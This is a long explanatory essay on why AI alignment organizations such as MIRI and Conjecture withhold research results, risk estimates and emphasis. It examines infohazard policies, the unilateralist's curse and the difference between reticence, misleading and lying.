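# Why AI Alignment Organizations Withhold Research and Estimates, and What Their Silence Shows

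## What alignment organizations keep back, and in what forms

AI alignment research tries to make advanced artificial intelligence do what people intend. Researchers distinguish it from work on capabilities, meaning what an AI system can do, because a very capable system may still pursue something its builders never wanted. The term "alignment organization" covers any nonprofit, team inside an AI company or philanthropic funder that states alignment as its aim.

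Alignment organizations publish many papers, forecasts and proposals for laws, but they also keep things back. Some withhold research results, some decline to say how likely they think their own work is to succeed, and some mention their gravest worry once and then talk about other matters. Strategic reticence means choosing to say less than one believes or knows because of the effects one expects from saying more. Donors, legislators and young researchers rely on these organizations for much of their understanding of the risk, and most of them can't independently fill in what is missing.

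### Four organizations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began in 2000 to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. Within a few years, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had shifted its focus to making such AI safe. MIRI now says on its website that alignment is "not on track to be solved" in time, and it campaigns for a halt to AI development.

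Conjecture, a company led by Connor Leahy, stated on its *Cognitive Emulation* page that its mission was to solve the alignment problem. According to the biographical article *Connor Leahy*, he announced in March 2026 that the Conjecture chapter was drawing to a close and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that has pressed governments for a pause.

The funder Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. When it announced the new name, it said it had supported AI safety since 2015, alongside grants for global health, housing and farm animal welfare (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

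Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, calls itself an "AI safety and research company" in *Making AI systems you can rely on*. It is a public benefit corporation, a business whose charter includes a public purpose. It sells the frontier AI systems it builds while also warning about their risks.

### Timelines, p(doom), success estimates and infohazards

Timelines are estimates of when AI of a given power will arrive. For example, Conjecture wrote that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, might be in use within the next decade.

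A person's p(doom) is the probability they give that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people in AI safety, Connor Leahy and his colleague Gabe Alfour put the chance that "we all die" at more than 10% unless progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) stops. AGI is AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Their estimate assumes that progress continues, while other people's estimates have different conditions or none. Some people count only extinction, while others also count a permanent loss of human control. Two people who both say 10% may therefore hold very different views of the risk.

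A success estimate is the probability an organization gives that its own research program, or alignment as a whole, will work. For example, a director might tell donors, "We think this has one chance in ten." She could consistently put p(doom) at 20%, because another team may solve the problem or it may turn out easier than she feared. The 90% chance that her program fails would be close to her p(doom) only if she thought that hardly anyone else had a workable approach.

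An infohazard is true information whose spread could cause harm. In alignment, the word mostly means a finding or message that could speed up dangerous AI, though some writers use it for facts that hurt whoever learns them. For example, a safety team studying why a model makes certain mistakes might discover a trick that halves the cost of training. Other scientists would like to have the trick, but the team has a reason to hesitate before publishing it, because it could also speed up dangerous AI.

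### A result, a number, the reasoning, the emphasis

An alignment organization can withhold four different things, and it may share one freely while withholding another. A post by Nate Soares, one of MIRI's senior staff, shows how fine these distinctions can be.

An organization can withhold research results but still describe the work in general terms. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Soares (2018) outlined the themes of MIRI's new lines of research but said that MIRI would not distribute the technical details "anytime soon". The researchers were looking for foundations that people could understand and steer for optimization, the process by which a learning system adjusts itself to do better at a task. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematically minded programmers. An outsider could learn the direction of the work and who started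 it, but not enough to repeat it or judge its progress. An organization can be more secretive still and conceal that a project exists, so that outsiders don't know to ask about it.

Soares described MIRI's chances of success without giving a percentage. He called its goal "difficult, but possible" and wrote that its research avenues "have a shot". He told engineers he hoped to recruit that he and others saw the work as having "a significant chance of boosting humanity's survival odds". Someone who privately put the chances at 5% or at 50% could have written all of these phrases. Readers cannot tell from the wording alone whether Soares withheld a figure or had only the rough sense that the phrases convey.

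An organization may also publish a number and withhold the reasoning behind it. A forecaster might give a 40% chance of AGI by some date without describing the experiment that persuaded her, because the description would tell competitors what to build. Her readers can then defer to the estimate or ignore it, but they cannot check it for mistakes. An organization may similarly leave out some of the reasoning behind its strategy. When Soares explained MIRI's strategy, he warned that he was conveying what he believed "but not necessarily why".

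Selective emphasis is the hardest form of withholding to detect, because a patient reader can find the belief in print. A funder might have a years-old page on human extinction on its website, while its officers speak at every conference about bias and job losses. Nobody there has hidden anything, but a legislator who hears the speeches will misjudge what worries the officers most. Detecting this kind of withholding requires comparing how often, how prominently and to whom people say things, which takes far more work than checking whether they have ever said them.

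Leahy and Alfour accuse much of the AI safety community of something close to this. Their main example is the responsible scaling policy, under which a company keeps building more powerful models as long as it meets set safety conditions. They write that many people praise such policies in public far more loudly than they voice their private belief that in a saner world all AGI progress would stop. The charge combines two complaints. Some of these people never published the belief at all, which is more than underemphasizing it. Others may have published it but pressed the milder position so hard that audiences took it for their whole view.

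Staff can say less publicly than their employer, or their employer can say less than staff would like. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, written by Zvi Mowshowitz during the 2026 dispute over candour about AI risk, discusses interviews that Palisade Research recorded with current and former employees of AI laboratories about their personal views on existential risk. Mowshowitz noted that such interviews tend to come from former employees. He attributed this to pressure on current ones, which he described as mainly cultural, sometimes a matter of permission, and strongest at Anthropic. The shortage of current employees fits his explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one, that the most worried employees leave. Mowshowitz himself writes that the most concerned employees keep resigning in order to talk.

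### Reticence, lying and having no view

People in this debate often use the same name for different things, and an invented case helps to separate them. The Harrow Institute has thirty researchers and one large program. Its senior staff agree, after debating it, that the program has about a 10% chance of working, because it depends on solving four problems. The team has made good progress on three, but nobody knows how to begin on the fourth. A donor writes to ask how likely the program is to succeed.

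The director might stay silent by leaving the letter unanswered or by replying that the Institute does not give odds. If she replies, the donor at least knows that the Institute may have an estimate she would want.

She might be vague: "This is a hard problem, but we believe that it can be solved." She could honestly write that whether her estimate was 10% or 60%, so the donor learns almost nothing, although she may feel that she has been given an answer.

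A director could mislead a donor with a true statement such as "We made strong progress this year on three of our problems, and outside reviewers thought highly of the work." She chose these facts because she expects the donor to conclude from them that success is more likely than failure, and she left out a fourth problem for the same reason.

A lie would be: "We think that we will probably succeed." The director believes the opposite and says it anyway.

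Suppose the director writes, "We have no estimate." At Harrow that is also a lie. But the director of another institute could truthfully write the same sentence if its researchers had never worked out a figure, or had tried and ended up scattered between 2% and 70%. The donor, who sees only the letter, cannot tell whether an institute has no view or is withholding one. Real organizations sometimes lack a shared view. Soares reported "significant uncertainty and disagreement about timelines" among MIRI's staff in 2018, and such a group may have no common date to disclose, even if each member has a private one.

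Leahy and Alfour would draw the lines elsewhere, because they count it as lying to hide one's beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things," whatever the speaker intends or feels about it. By that definition, Harrow's director lies when she sends the flattering list of achievements. She may even lie by staying silent, if she knows donors habitually assume that a research institute expects to succeed.

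A commenter on the essay objected that hardly anyone uses the word that way. He granted that hiding a belief can be misleading, and that one might argue it is dishonest, but he said most people would call it a lie by omission at most, and would think that less bad than an ordinary lie. He gave the example of someone who would like a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because $15 can pass. In his view, she deceives nobody as long as she doesn't misstate her preference when the subject comes up.

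The commenter has the stronger argument about how to use the word "lie". If every silence that leaves a false impression is a lie, we have no separate word for what Harrow's director does when she declines to give odds, and we have decided whether she may decline before looking at her reasons. It is more useful to keep "lie" for asserting what one believes is false, "misleading" for choosing true words to plant a false belief, and "reticence" for saying less than one could. But the commenter's point does not settle Leahy and Alfour's complaint. A donor who gives a million dollars because of the flattering list is as badly informed as one who gives it because of a lie, and she will not much care which word applies. The minimum-wage case also helps only those who answer frankly when asked.

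### Blanket and selective silence

Organizations also differ in when they decide to stay silent. Suppose Harrow's board ruled in January that the Institute would never publish success estimates, and the staff worked out their 10% estimate in June. The board did not know the figure when it made the rule, and the rule would also have covered an estimate of 60%. This is blanket silence, which applies to good and bad news alike.

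Suppose instead that Harrow had no rule. It published an estimate of 40% one year and 35% the next. In the third year the estimate was 10%, and the director decided that estimates were a distraction and published none. That silence is selective because the director chose it after seeing the estimate. The annual report would omit the estimate in either case, so a reader who does not know the Institute's rules, or does not believe that it follows them, cannot tell whether the silence is selective or required by a rule.

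Most withholding policies combine a general rule with case-by-case decisions. MIRI's 2018 policy of keeping most results internal by default came close to a blanket rule, but it let staff release a result by explicit decision. Some organizations instead publish by default and withhold only what alarms them.

### Four reasons for withholding

People who defend reticence give four main reasons, and each fits some kinds of withholding better than others. The fear of speeding up dangerous AI can justify keeping a training method secret, but it is a poor reason for an organization to hide pessimism about its own prospects. The worry about political access concerns the Overton window, the range of positions a person can state in politics without being dismissed. This worry applies to what organizations emphasize and which policies they demand, but has little to do with technical results.

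The reasons also differ in whom silence is supposed to protect. When the reason is political access, silence first protects the speaker, who would lose influence by being candid, and the benefit to everyone else depends on how she uses that influence. This is why Leahy and Alfour call such tactics "lying for personal gain", while the people who use them say they are giving up frankness to get results. Organizations also stay silent for ordinary reasons, such as keeping donors or staying ahead of a rival, and outsiders will often find it hard to distinguish these from the reasons in the table.

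| Reason for withholding | What it covers | Whom disclosure would harm, if the reason is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Published work could speed up dangerous AI | Research results, and reasoning that points toward a working method | Everyone who would face powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it |
| Numbers mislead, or give away the reasoning behind them | Timelines, p(doom) and success estimates | Readers who take a guess for a measurement and plan by it; everyone, if the number gives developers a useful hint |
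| Pessimism could cause panic or fulfil itself | Low success estimates, high p(doom), bleak assessments of the field | People who act rashly out of fear; people whom the research would have protected, if researchers and donors give up |
| Blunt speech could cost political access | Emphasis, and support for policies outside the Overton window | The organization, which loses its hearing; the public, if the organization would have won useful rules |

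## Withholding research that might speed up AI

A finding from safety research can indirectly speed up AI development. Suppose a team at Harrow, the invented institute, develops a tool for reading what each part of a neural network does, hoping to catch models that conceal their aims. While testing it, the team notices that a third of the network contributes almost nothing to the output, and mentions this in a paper. Engineers at an AI company read the paper and redesign their own network to make use of that third. This makes training cheaper, so they can afford a larger model, and the company reaches AI of a given power six months sooner, which leaves Harrow and everyone else working on safety six months less to finish.

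Any of these steps can fail. The engineers may already know about the idle parts, or the flaw may occur only in small models like the one Harrow tested. The lost six months matter only if people would have used them well. But Harrow can't count on its best work being harmless. Researchers probably need to understand how AI works to align it, and people who understand how it works can often improve it. A deep alignment result may therefore help a company's engineers more than a shallow one.

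### When to publish

Harrow could publish whenever the expected gain in safety exceeds the expected harm from acceleration, measured in the same units. "Expected" means that each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability.

The sums change if other people would soon find the same thing, because publication then only brings forward what was going to happen anyway. Let s be the probability that safety researchers would soon get the result without Harrow, and c the probability that AI companies would. Harrow should publish when

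(1 − s) × G > (1 − c) × H

If others are likely to rediscover the result, both the gain and the harm from publishing it shrink. When s and c are both 90%, each falls to a tenth of its former size. The larger one is still larger, so the right choice for Harrow is the same, though it matters less.

The answer can change when s and c differ. Suppose Harrow puts the gain from publishing (G) at 4 and the harm (H) at 10. If nobody else would find the result, Harrow should withhold it. But AI companies look hard for ways to train models more cheaply, so perhaps there is an 80% chance that they would soon find this one (c) and a 30% chance that safety researchers would (s). Publishing would then add 70% of the gain, or 2.8, and 20% of the harm, or 2, so Harrow should publish.

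The belief that someone will find an idea anyway is also convenient for a researcher who wants credit for discovering it. Some alignment researchers instead treat it as a reason to wait. If anyone building AGI must come across an idea, these researchers would rather keep it private, work out what follows from it, and discuss it freely once someone else has published it. They lose their colleagues' help in the meantime, but they avoid making the idea public any sooner.

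Nobody can measure G or H. A different director at Harrow, equally careful and well informed, might have estimated G at 12 and published without hesitation.

### The unilateralist's curse

Such errors don't cancel out across a field, because a result becomes public as soon as one group publishes it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any one of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects everyone. It shows that if each person acts on their own judgement, someone will take harmful steps too often. The most optimistic person decides for the group, just as the bidder who most overestimates a painting's value tends to win the auction and overpay.

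In their model, an action has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each of N agents estimates V with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, one agent takes a harmful action with probability p = 1 − F(−V), and at least one of the N agents does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose five groups have the same result and each is deciding whether to publish it. Publishing would do harm, with a true value one standard deviation below zero, where the standard deviation measures how widely the groups' estimates scatter. A group will publish only if it overestimates the value by more than one standard deviation. If the groups' errors are independent and normally distributed, each group has about a 16% chance of publishing and an 84% chance of correctly withholding the result. The chance that all five withhold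 it is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42%. So there is a 58% chance that at least one publishes, even though each group alone would probably have made the right decision.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents in this position should ask for more than a positive estimate. An agent who finds herself wanting to act should imagine that everyone else has looked at the same question and decided against it, and lower her estimate accordingly. With values centred on zero and errors as large as the spread of those values, they calculated that each of two agents should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only above 1. Applying a bar of 1 to the publication example gives these probabilities:

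| Groups able to publish | Harmful result (true value −1) gets out, no bar | Harmful result gets out, bar of 1 | Good result (true value +1) gets out, bar of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 50% |
| 2 | 29% | 4% | 75% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 97% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | over 99% |

When five groups have the same result, few good results go unpublished under the higher bar, because only one group needs to publish. Under the same bar, a group that alone has a result would withhold half of its good results, and the unilateralist's curse gives it no reason for extra caution.

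A group often doesn't know whether others are doing the same research. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. At first he decided to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared a German bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

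The model also assumes that the groups err independently and care only about the common good. Alignment researchers read one another's work and may make the same mistakes. If all five groups always erred together, the chance of a harmful publication would be back to 16%. On the other hand, publishing helps researchers win jobs and grants, which could raise everyone's estimates.

The groups may be unable to resolve this by talking, because discussing a dangerous result could spread it. Bostrom and colleagues also consider a majority vote or, where nobody can hold one, doing what one thinks the majority would choose. Alignment researchers have proposed a narrower norm for things they hear from each other. If a researcher shares something she considers dangerous, her colleagues keep it to themselves even if they think it is trivial, unless they already knew it or later work it out on their own.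 This makes it safer for people to talk to each other when they disagree about what is dangerous.

Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, is a hard case for this kind of deference. Most people with his access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the others. They also concede that deference does harm in a group whose members are already too reluctant to act alone. An alignment organization with a strong habit of secrecy could be such a group.

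### Conjecture's infohazard policy

Organizations can also share a result with only some people, which keeps part of the benefit and avoids part of the harm. Conjecture tried to turn this into rules in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). The policy applied only to information that could speed up the arrival of AGI, and it explicitly excluded facts that were merely bad for Conjecture's reputation.

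Conjecture labeled every project secret, private or public. Staff could discuss a secret project only with named individuals, a private one only with members of named groups, such as another alignment organization, and a public one with anyone, though Conjecture still asked them to use discretion. Each secret or private project had an access document listing who knew about it and which details they could share more widely. Staff on a secret project could tell colleagues that they were working on something secret, but nothing more. If an outsider asked directly, they were supposed to admit that Conjecture had a policy of hiding some things and explain why.

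Conjecture supported these restrictions with a simple calculation. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is only 21%. If each has a 99% chance, it is still only 74%. A company that shares all its secrets with every employee should therefore expect a leak.

Connor Leahy was the "infohazard coordinator" and had access to every secret and private project. Three colleagues were next in line for the role, in a set order. Leahy and the project's leader chose the label for each new project. Anyone could ask for a project to be secret, and Leahy had to justify refusing. He also judged whether a leak was deliberate, and anyone who leaked deliberately would lose their job. If Leahy was under suspicion, the next in line would judge.

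Opening a project up was much harder than closing it. A secret project could become private if the coordinator and everyone on the project agreed. Making a private project public required the agreement of every member and the approval of a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Because any member could block release, this rule creates the reverse form of the unilateralist's curse that Bostrom and colleagues describe. If five members independently judge a result that is worth publishing by one standard deviation, there is a 58% chance that at least one will object. They would presumably talk it over, which helps, but each person who joins a project still makes it harder to release.

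A common complaint about Conjecture's policy is that it specifies who decides but barely defines what counts as hazardous. Conjecture gave five examples: code, a technique or a specific theory that makes networks train faster, and revealing that Conjecture had used a known technique for faster training or was interested in using one. Beyond these, it said that any new project that "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress" should start out secret. An alignment researcher could say that of nearly all her work. The policy would not help her with the hard cases, such as a tool for reading networks that might also show engineers how to improve them.

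The complaint is fair, but it would be difficult to do much better, because a detailed public list of dangerous kinds of result would point rival developers to the most promising lines of research. Conjecture planned to write better guidelines after trying the policy for some months. In the meantime, the rules relied heavily on the judgement of one man, who also ran the company.

### Messages that could speed up AI

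The last two of Conjecture's examples involve no new technique. A rival who learns that Conjecture is using a published method gains only a reason to look at it again, but Conjecture thought even that attention was dangerous. A general message can attract much more attention. Someone who persuades the public that AI will soon be enormously powerful may also persuade investors to fund it, and a short timeline can have the same effect.

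Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, wrote in 2026 that caution about messaging that could shorten AI timelines had constrained everything he had written in 13 years there and every major project he had seen his colleagues work on. He said that MIRI's staff took very seriously their responsibility not to contribute to the AI race by accident, but he did not claim that MIRI was withholding a large store of technical secrets.

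He was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had accused MIRI of having done that. Alexander said that MIRI introduced DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, to its funders. He also said that MIRI got Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who later co-founded OpenAI, interested in AI and built up excitement about superintelligence in Silicon Valley. MIRI also warned that a superintelligence might destroy the world, but Alexander thought a more strategic organization would have foreseen that investors would take less notice of the warning.

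The DeepMind part of the story is well supported. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, reports that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with the investor Peter Thiel. *Book Review*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, describes how that connection happened. Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg were looking for money in America and went to the Singularity Summit, a gathering of people who expected superhuman AI. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, and Thiel invested.

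Bensinger called the larger story, that MIRI started the deep learning revolution, a myth, which he said spreads because it is funny and suits Altman. He doubted that MIRI had shortened timelines on balance, and thought any such effect was small. He added that MIRI had privately expressed scepticism about OpenAI early on, and that others had told MIRI that supporting Altman and Musk was crucial.

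Neither Alexander nor Bensinger shows how much sooner or later powerful AI would have come without MIRI. Hassabis and Legg had already decided to build AGI when they met Thiel, and they might have found another investor within months. But if they had failed, DeepMind might have started years later or not at all. Alexander went too far in blaming MIRI for "all of our current problems", since many causes of AI progress had nothing to do with MIRI. Bensinger's defence is also incomplete, because MIRI's long habit of caution shows what its staff intended, and staff who meant to be careful could still have sped up AI by introducing DeepMind's founders to Thiel at a conference.

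Bensinger wants AI companies to speak up about the danger, and in the same reply he attacked Anthropic for failing to warn the public loudly enough. The two positions are consistent if a warning now does more good than harm. When DeepMind was seeking its first funding, telling a rich man that AI could transform the world might have given him a new idea. By 2026 investors had heard this many times, so repeating it would speed up AI much less, while many legislators had not yet heard the warning.

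### The cost to alignment

Critics within the field argue that withholding research slows alignment more than it slows capabilities. In terms of the rule, they think worried researchers underestimate G and overestimate H.

A researcher who can't discuss her work can't have others check it for mistakes, and her colleagues may spend a year repeating it. Conjecture acknowledged this problem in its policy, writing that nearly all ideas are valuable only as input to other people's thinking. The companies that build the most powerful systems also have to adopt whatever alignment method works, and their engineers can't adopt one they have never read about. The only benefit of withholding is a delay in AI progress, which these critics expect to be short because alignment researchers do a small part of AI research and the rest continues.

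The critics also worry about who will speak for the field. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who warn about AI, became eminent researchers by publishing work that advanced it. If young people who share their worries refuse to publish such work, the next generation of famous AI researchers will mostly be people who aren't worried. One critic thinks the excess caution arises because people dread making things worse more than they hope to make them better. They dismiss an uncertain benefit as wishful thinking but treat an equally uncertain harm as a real danger.

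Defenders of withholding reply that researchers can publish some papers and withhold others. They argue that some papers would speed up AI a great deal while barely helping safety, and that a researcher who has decided never to think about acceleration won't notice when she is writing one. One researcher who decides case by case finds it stressful and expects never to know whether he got it right, but he still prefers it to any blanket policy. On credibility, defenders say the public has more reason to trust an expert whose salary doesn't come from an AGI company. They also doubt that changing who becomes a famous professor could matter in time, because that kind of reputation takes decades to build.

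Another defence is that publishing by mistake is worse than withholding by mistake. If researchers withhold work unnecessarily, they slow alignment, but they slow capabilities more. If they publish work they should have withheld, they speed up capabilities in exchange for alignment work of little value. But this holds only if withholding slows capabilities more than alignment, which the critics deny.

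The critics are most convincing when they object to broad secrecy, in which an organization hides whole lines of conceptual work because some part might help an AI company. Such work greatly needs criticism, and turning a half-finished theory into faster training takes a long time. The critics are much less convincing about a specific trick that halves the cost of training. Engineers could use it within weeks, and it has little value for safety, so alignment researchers lose almost nothing if it stays hidden.

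### Publication norms and quieter laboratories

Recent proposals draw a similar line between subjects that are safe to share and particular methods that may not be. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes some research on testing AI for dangerous capabilities as an "area of mutual interest", which even rivals have reason to share. It says that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities, rather than testing for them, may be too sensitive to share. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which discusses AI systems that do scientific research, warns that excessive secrecy can obstruct independent safety research. It recommends controlling dangerous capabilities, users and actions instead of restricting whole fields.

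Computer security researchers who find a flaw commonly tell the software's maker first and the public later. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, notes that Shevlane and Dafoe warned in 2020 against copying such rules wholesale. Whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more depends on the field. A software company can usually repair a flaw once it knows about it, but nobody can issue a repair for a cheaper way to train AI. The survey considers the balance unsettled for AI research agents, because the same system can speed up both protective and harmful science, and no public test yet measures which it helps more. Such agents could also speed up rediscovery, which would shorten the delay gained by withholding.

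At least one leading laboratory has reportedly become more secretive for commercial reasons. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers to protect its lead in AI. The report drew on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, DeepMind now waits six months before releasing papers that it considers strategic. One of its researchers could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper today. Google researchers published that paper, which described the design behind most current language models, in 2017.

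Whatever its motive, this secrecy may slow the spread of capabilities, because competitors who can't read about a method have to discover it themselves. It also weakens the assumption that the leading companies already know what a published alignment result contains. When companies published most of what they knew, Harrow could look up whether they had already found the idle third of the network. Now it has to guess, so its estimate of c is less reliable and could be too high or too low.

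The same scientists also described withholding that has little to do with acceleration. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports them saying that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models performed poorly and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Such studies could help outsiders judge which systems to trust, and most would give little help to anyone trying to build a more powerful one, so under the publication rule DeepMind should have published most of them.

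## MIRI's policy of keeping research undisclosed by default

Four years before Conjecture wrote its infohazard rules, MIRI adopted a policy that covered far more than hazardous findings. In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. He called this "nondisclosed-by-default". Unlike scientists at most research institutes, MIRI's researchers would now need a reason to publish a result, and it would not usually be enough that the result was interesting and probably harmless.

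Soares did not say who would make these decisions, how long they might take or when MIRI would review the policy. He described closed research sessions whose ideas could be shared outside only after "some lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's active support. One defender of the policy interpreted it more loosely, saying that researchers could publish their work if everyone on the project thought it should obviously be public, because the policy existed to help them and not to burden them with procedure.

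MIRI withheld the technical details of its search for new foundations for optimization, which it had begun in 2017. An older program, Agent Foundations, continued partly in public. Its researchers study how a system can reason and make decisions about a world that it is part of. In 2018 two of them, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, published "Embedded Agency", a long introduction to the subject, and colleagues posted dozens of shorter pieces. But in its review of that year, MIRI reported that the non-public share of its research was larger than Garrabrant, who led the program, had expected.

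### Five reasons, mostly about speed

Soares's reasons rest on what he called deconfusion, which means learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 as much as it confuses a ten-year-old who wonders what happens if you subtract it from both sides of an equation. Later mathematicians worked out clear concepts that students can now learn. MIRI hoped to do the same for ideas such as "optimization", which Soares admitted he couldn't yet explain without care.

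He gave five reasons for keeping this work private. Most of them would hold even if nothing MIRI discovered could speed up AI.

| Reason | What it concerns | Would it hold if MIRI's results were all harmless? |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI is in a hurry to reduce the risk of catastrophe | Speed | Yes, if publishing slows research down |
| Half-confused ideas would not help many outsiders | Usefulness | Yes |
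| Researchers progress faster if they don't have to explain their intuitions to a wide audience | Speed and focus | Yes |
| Insights about alignment might lead to insights about capabilities, and researchers think more freely without that worry | Hazard, and the effect of fearing it | Only while researchers are unsure that the results are harmless |
| Researchers can share an idea with colleagues first and judge its dangers later, before releasing it more widely | Speed, and hazard | Only while researchers are unsure that the results are harmless |

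Soares compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's notebooks to explain why half-formed ideas are of little use to others. Faraday discovered a great deal about electricity and magnetism but could only convey it through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed the same intuitions in a few equations. Soares thought most scientists would lose little by skipping the notebooks and waiting for the equations. He doubted that readers were getting much from MIRI's papers, because they often misunderstood why MIRI had written them.

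Soares's comparison with Faraday also weakens his case. By his own account, Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday. If Faraday had kept his notebooks private by default, Maxwell would have lacked the work he needed, even if most scientists were unaffected. Soares acknowledged that a few researchers outside MIRI were working on the same problems and that losing their collaboration was a real drawback. He invited them to get in touch or to join MIRI, but that helps only those who already know that MIRI has something they need.

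Being in a hurry is also a better reason for not writing papers than for keeping research secret. A researcher too busy to write a paper can still put her rough notes online in a few minutes. To justify keeping the notes private, MIRI needed the argument either that they might be dangerous or that people think better when they know nobody outside will read them.

### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

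Soares made the argument about danger with two examples from mathematics, which show why it might be hard to tell in advance whether an idea will help people build more powerful AI.

Interval arithmetic keeps track of errors in a calculation. An ordinary program returns 2 as the square root of 4. But if the 4 came from a measurement, the true value might be anywhere between 3.9 and 4.1. A program that uses interval arithmetic takes both bounds and returns bounds on the answer, about 1.97 and 2.03. The user knows how large the error could be, but the calculation is no faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, AI developers could use them to make their systems safer without making them more powerful, and MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

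Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use it to understand their algorithms. Nobody can sort photographs of cats with probability theory alone, though, and an engineer can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability. Mathematicians who worked on the theory in the eighteenth century could not have foreseen its role in machine learning. If MIRI's discoveries were like probability theory, publishing them might speed up AI in ways that nobody would notice for years. Soares concluded that MIRI should be cautious and sometimes delay publication for a very long time.

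He called both possibilities plausible and did not say which was more likely. The argument would apply to almost any basic research, since almost any of it might turn out to be useful. It is stronger for MIRI's 2017 research than for most alignment theory, because MIRI was trying to build an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train modern AI. Gradient descent adjusts a neural network in many small steps to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted its alternative to be as broadly applicable and easier to align. Soares said MIRI was not trying to beat existing methods on speed or efficiency, and that its algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures anytime soon. Still, AI companies would have been very interested in a working alternative to gradient descent.

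The danger also depends on how soon AGI arrives. If existing methods are about to produce it, developers have no time to turn a new theory into more powerful AI, so MIRI's results could do little harm. If AGI is decades away, they could do more. MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was close. But MIRI's need for haste is greatest if AGI is close, so no single timeline makes all five of his reasons as strong as possible.

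### Thinking in closed rooms

Soares's most unusual claim was that secrecy helped researchers think. He wrote that many people at MIRI, including him, flinched away from an idea if they hadn't worked out whether it could help someone build more powerful AI. Working that out took effort, so they usually hadn't done it. He feared they were avoiding a large area of thought that might contain most of the insights they were looking for.

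MIRI therefore tried closed rooms and retreats, where everyone understood that nothing they said would be shared outside. Researchers reported that they could think more freely there and that their brainstorming went further. Soares wrote that MIRI had "empirically observed" this, but the evidence was the researchers' own accounts. He did not say how many of them tried it or report any comparison with similar sessions in which people were free to share their ideas.

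The comparison matters because a closed retreat differs from an ordinary working day in ways besides secrecy. People are away from their usual distractions and spend the whole day with a few colleagues who care about the same problem. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) notes that small research retreats often produce unusually good conversations, which it attributes largely to retreats being new and short, without mentioning secrecy. A researcher may also feel that she is thinking more freely without having better ideas.

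The claim is still believable. One reader of Soares's announcement recognized the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid publicly discussing how to prevent certain attacks in case they give someone the idea. He said that having to separate what you think about from what you discuss is a real burden. MIRI could have tested the claim with fairly little effort by assigning problems at random to open and closed sessions and asking colleagues to rate the resulting ideas without knowing which session each came from.

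### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed five drawbacks to the policy and expected them to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers. It would no longer speed up other people's work by sharing insights as they arose, and it would get less feedback from visitors and outside scientists. Donors would find it harder to tell whether MIRI deserved their support. Keeping secrets would also take administrative work and strain relationships.

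MIRI planned to make up for some of the lost recruiting. Soares was not very worried about slowing down outsiders, because he doubted that MIRI's current ideas would help them much. He expected that MIRI would "probably" suffer the other three drawbacks in full: less feedback, less funding and more overhead. He said these drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier.

Recruiting went fairly well. In 2018 MIRI ran eight workshops for computer scientists interested in AI risk and hosted nine research interns. It had aimed to hire about ten researchers in two years, and by December 2019 it had hired eight, with a ninth due to start in February. MIRI also did not run short of money. It spent about $3.75 million in 2018 and more than $7.4 million in 2020.

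Other researchers noticed costs that Soares had mentioned only briefly. Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement on the discussion site LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*. A doctoral student replied that he was planning a dissertation on AI systems that limit their own impact, and that it would be frustrating to spend years rediscovering something MIRI already knew. Still, he understood MIRI's reasons and thought the policy might be beneficial.

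Another reader argued that a student who might join MIRI in five years would arrive knowing less if MIRI published little, because she would prepare by reading its work. He suggested that MIRI post even rough scraps once it was confident that they were safe, because dedicated readers would still study them. A third commenter called the policy "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building the field, but thought it sensible for an organization that cared only about research progress, which was how Soares had described MIRI.

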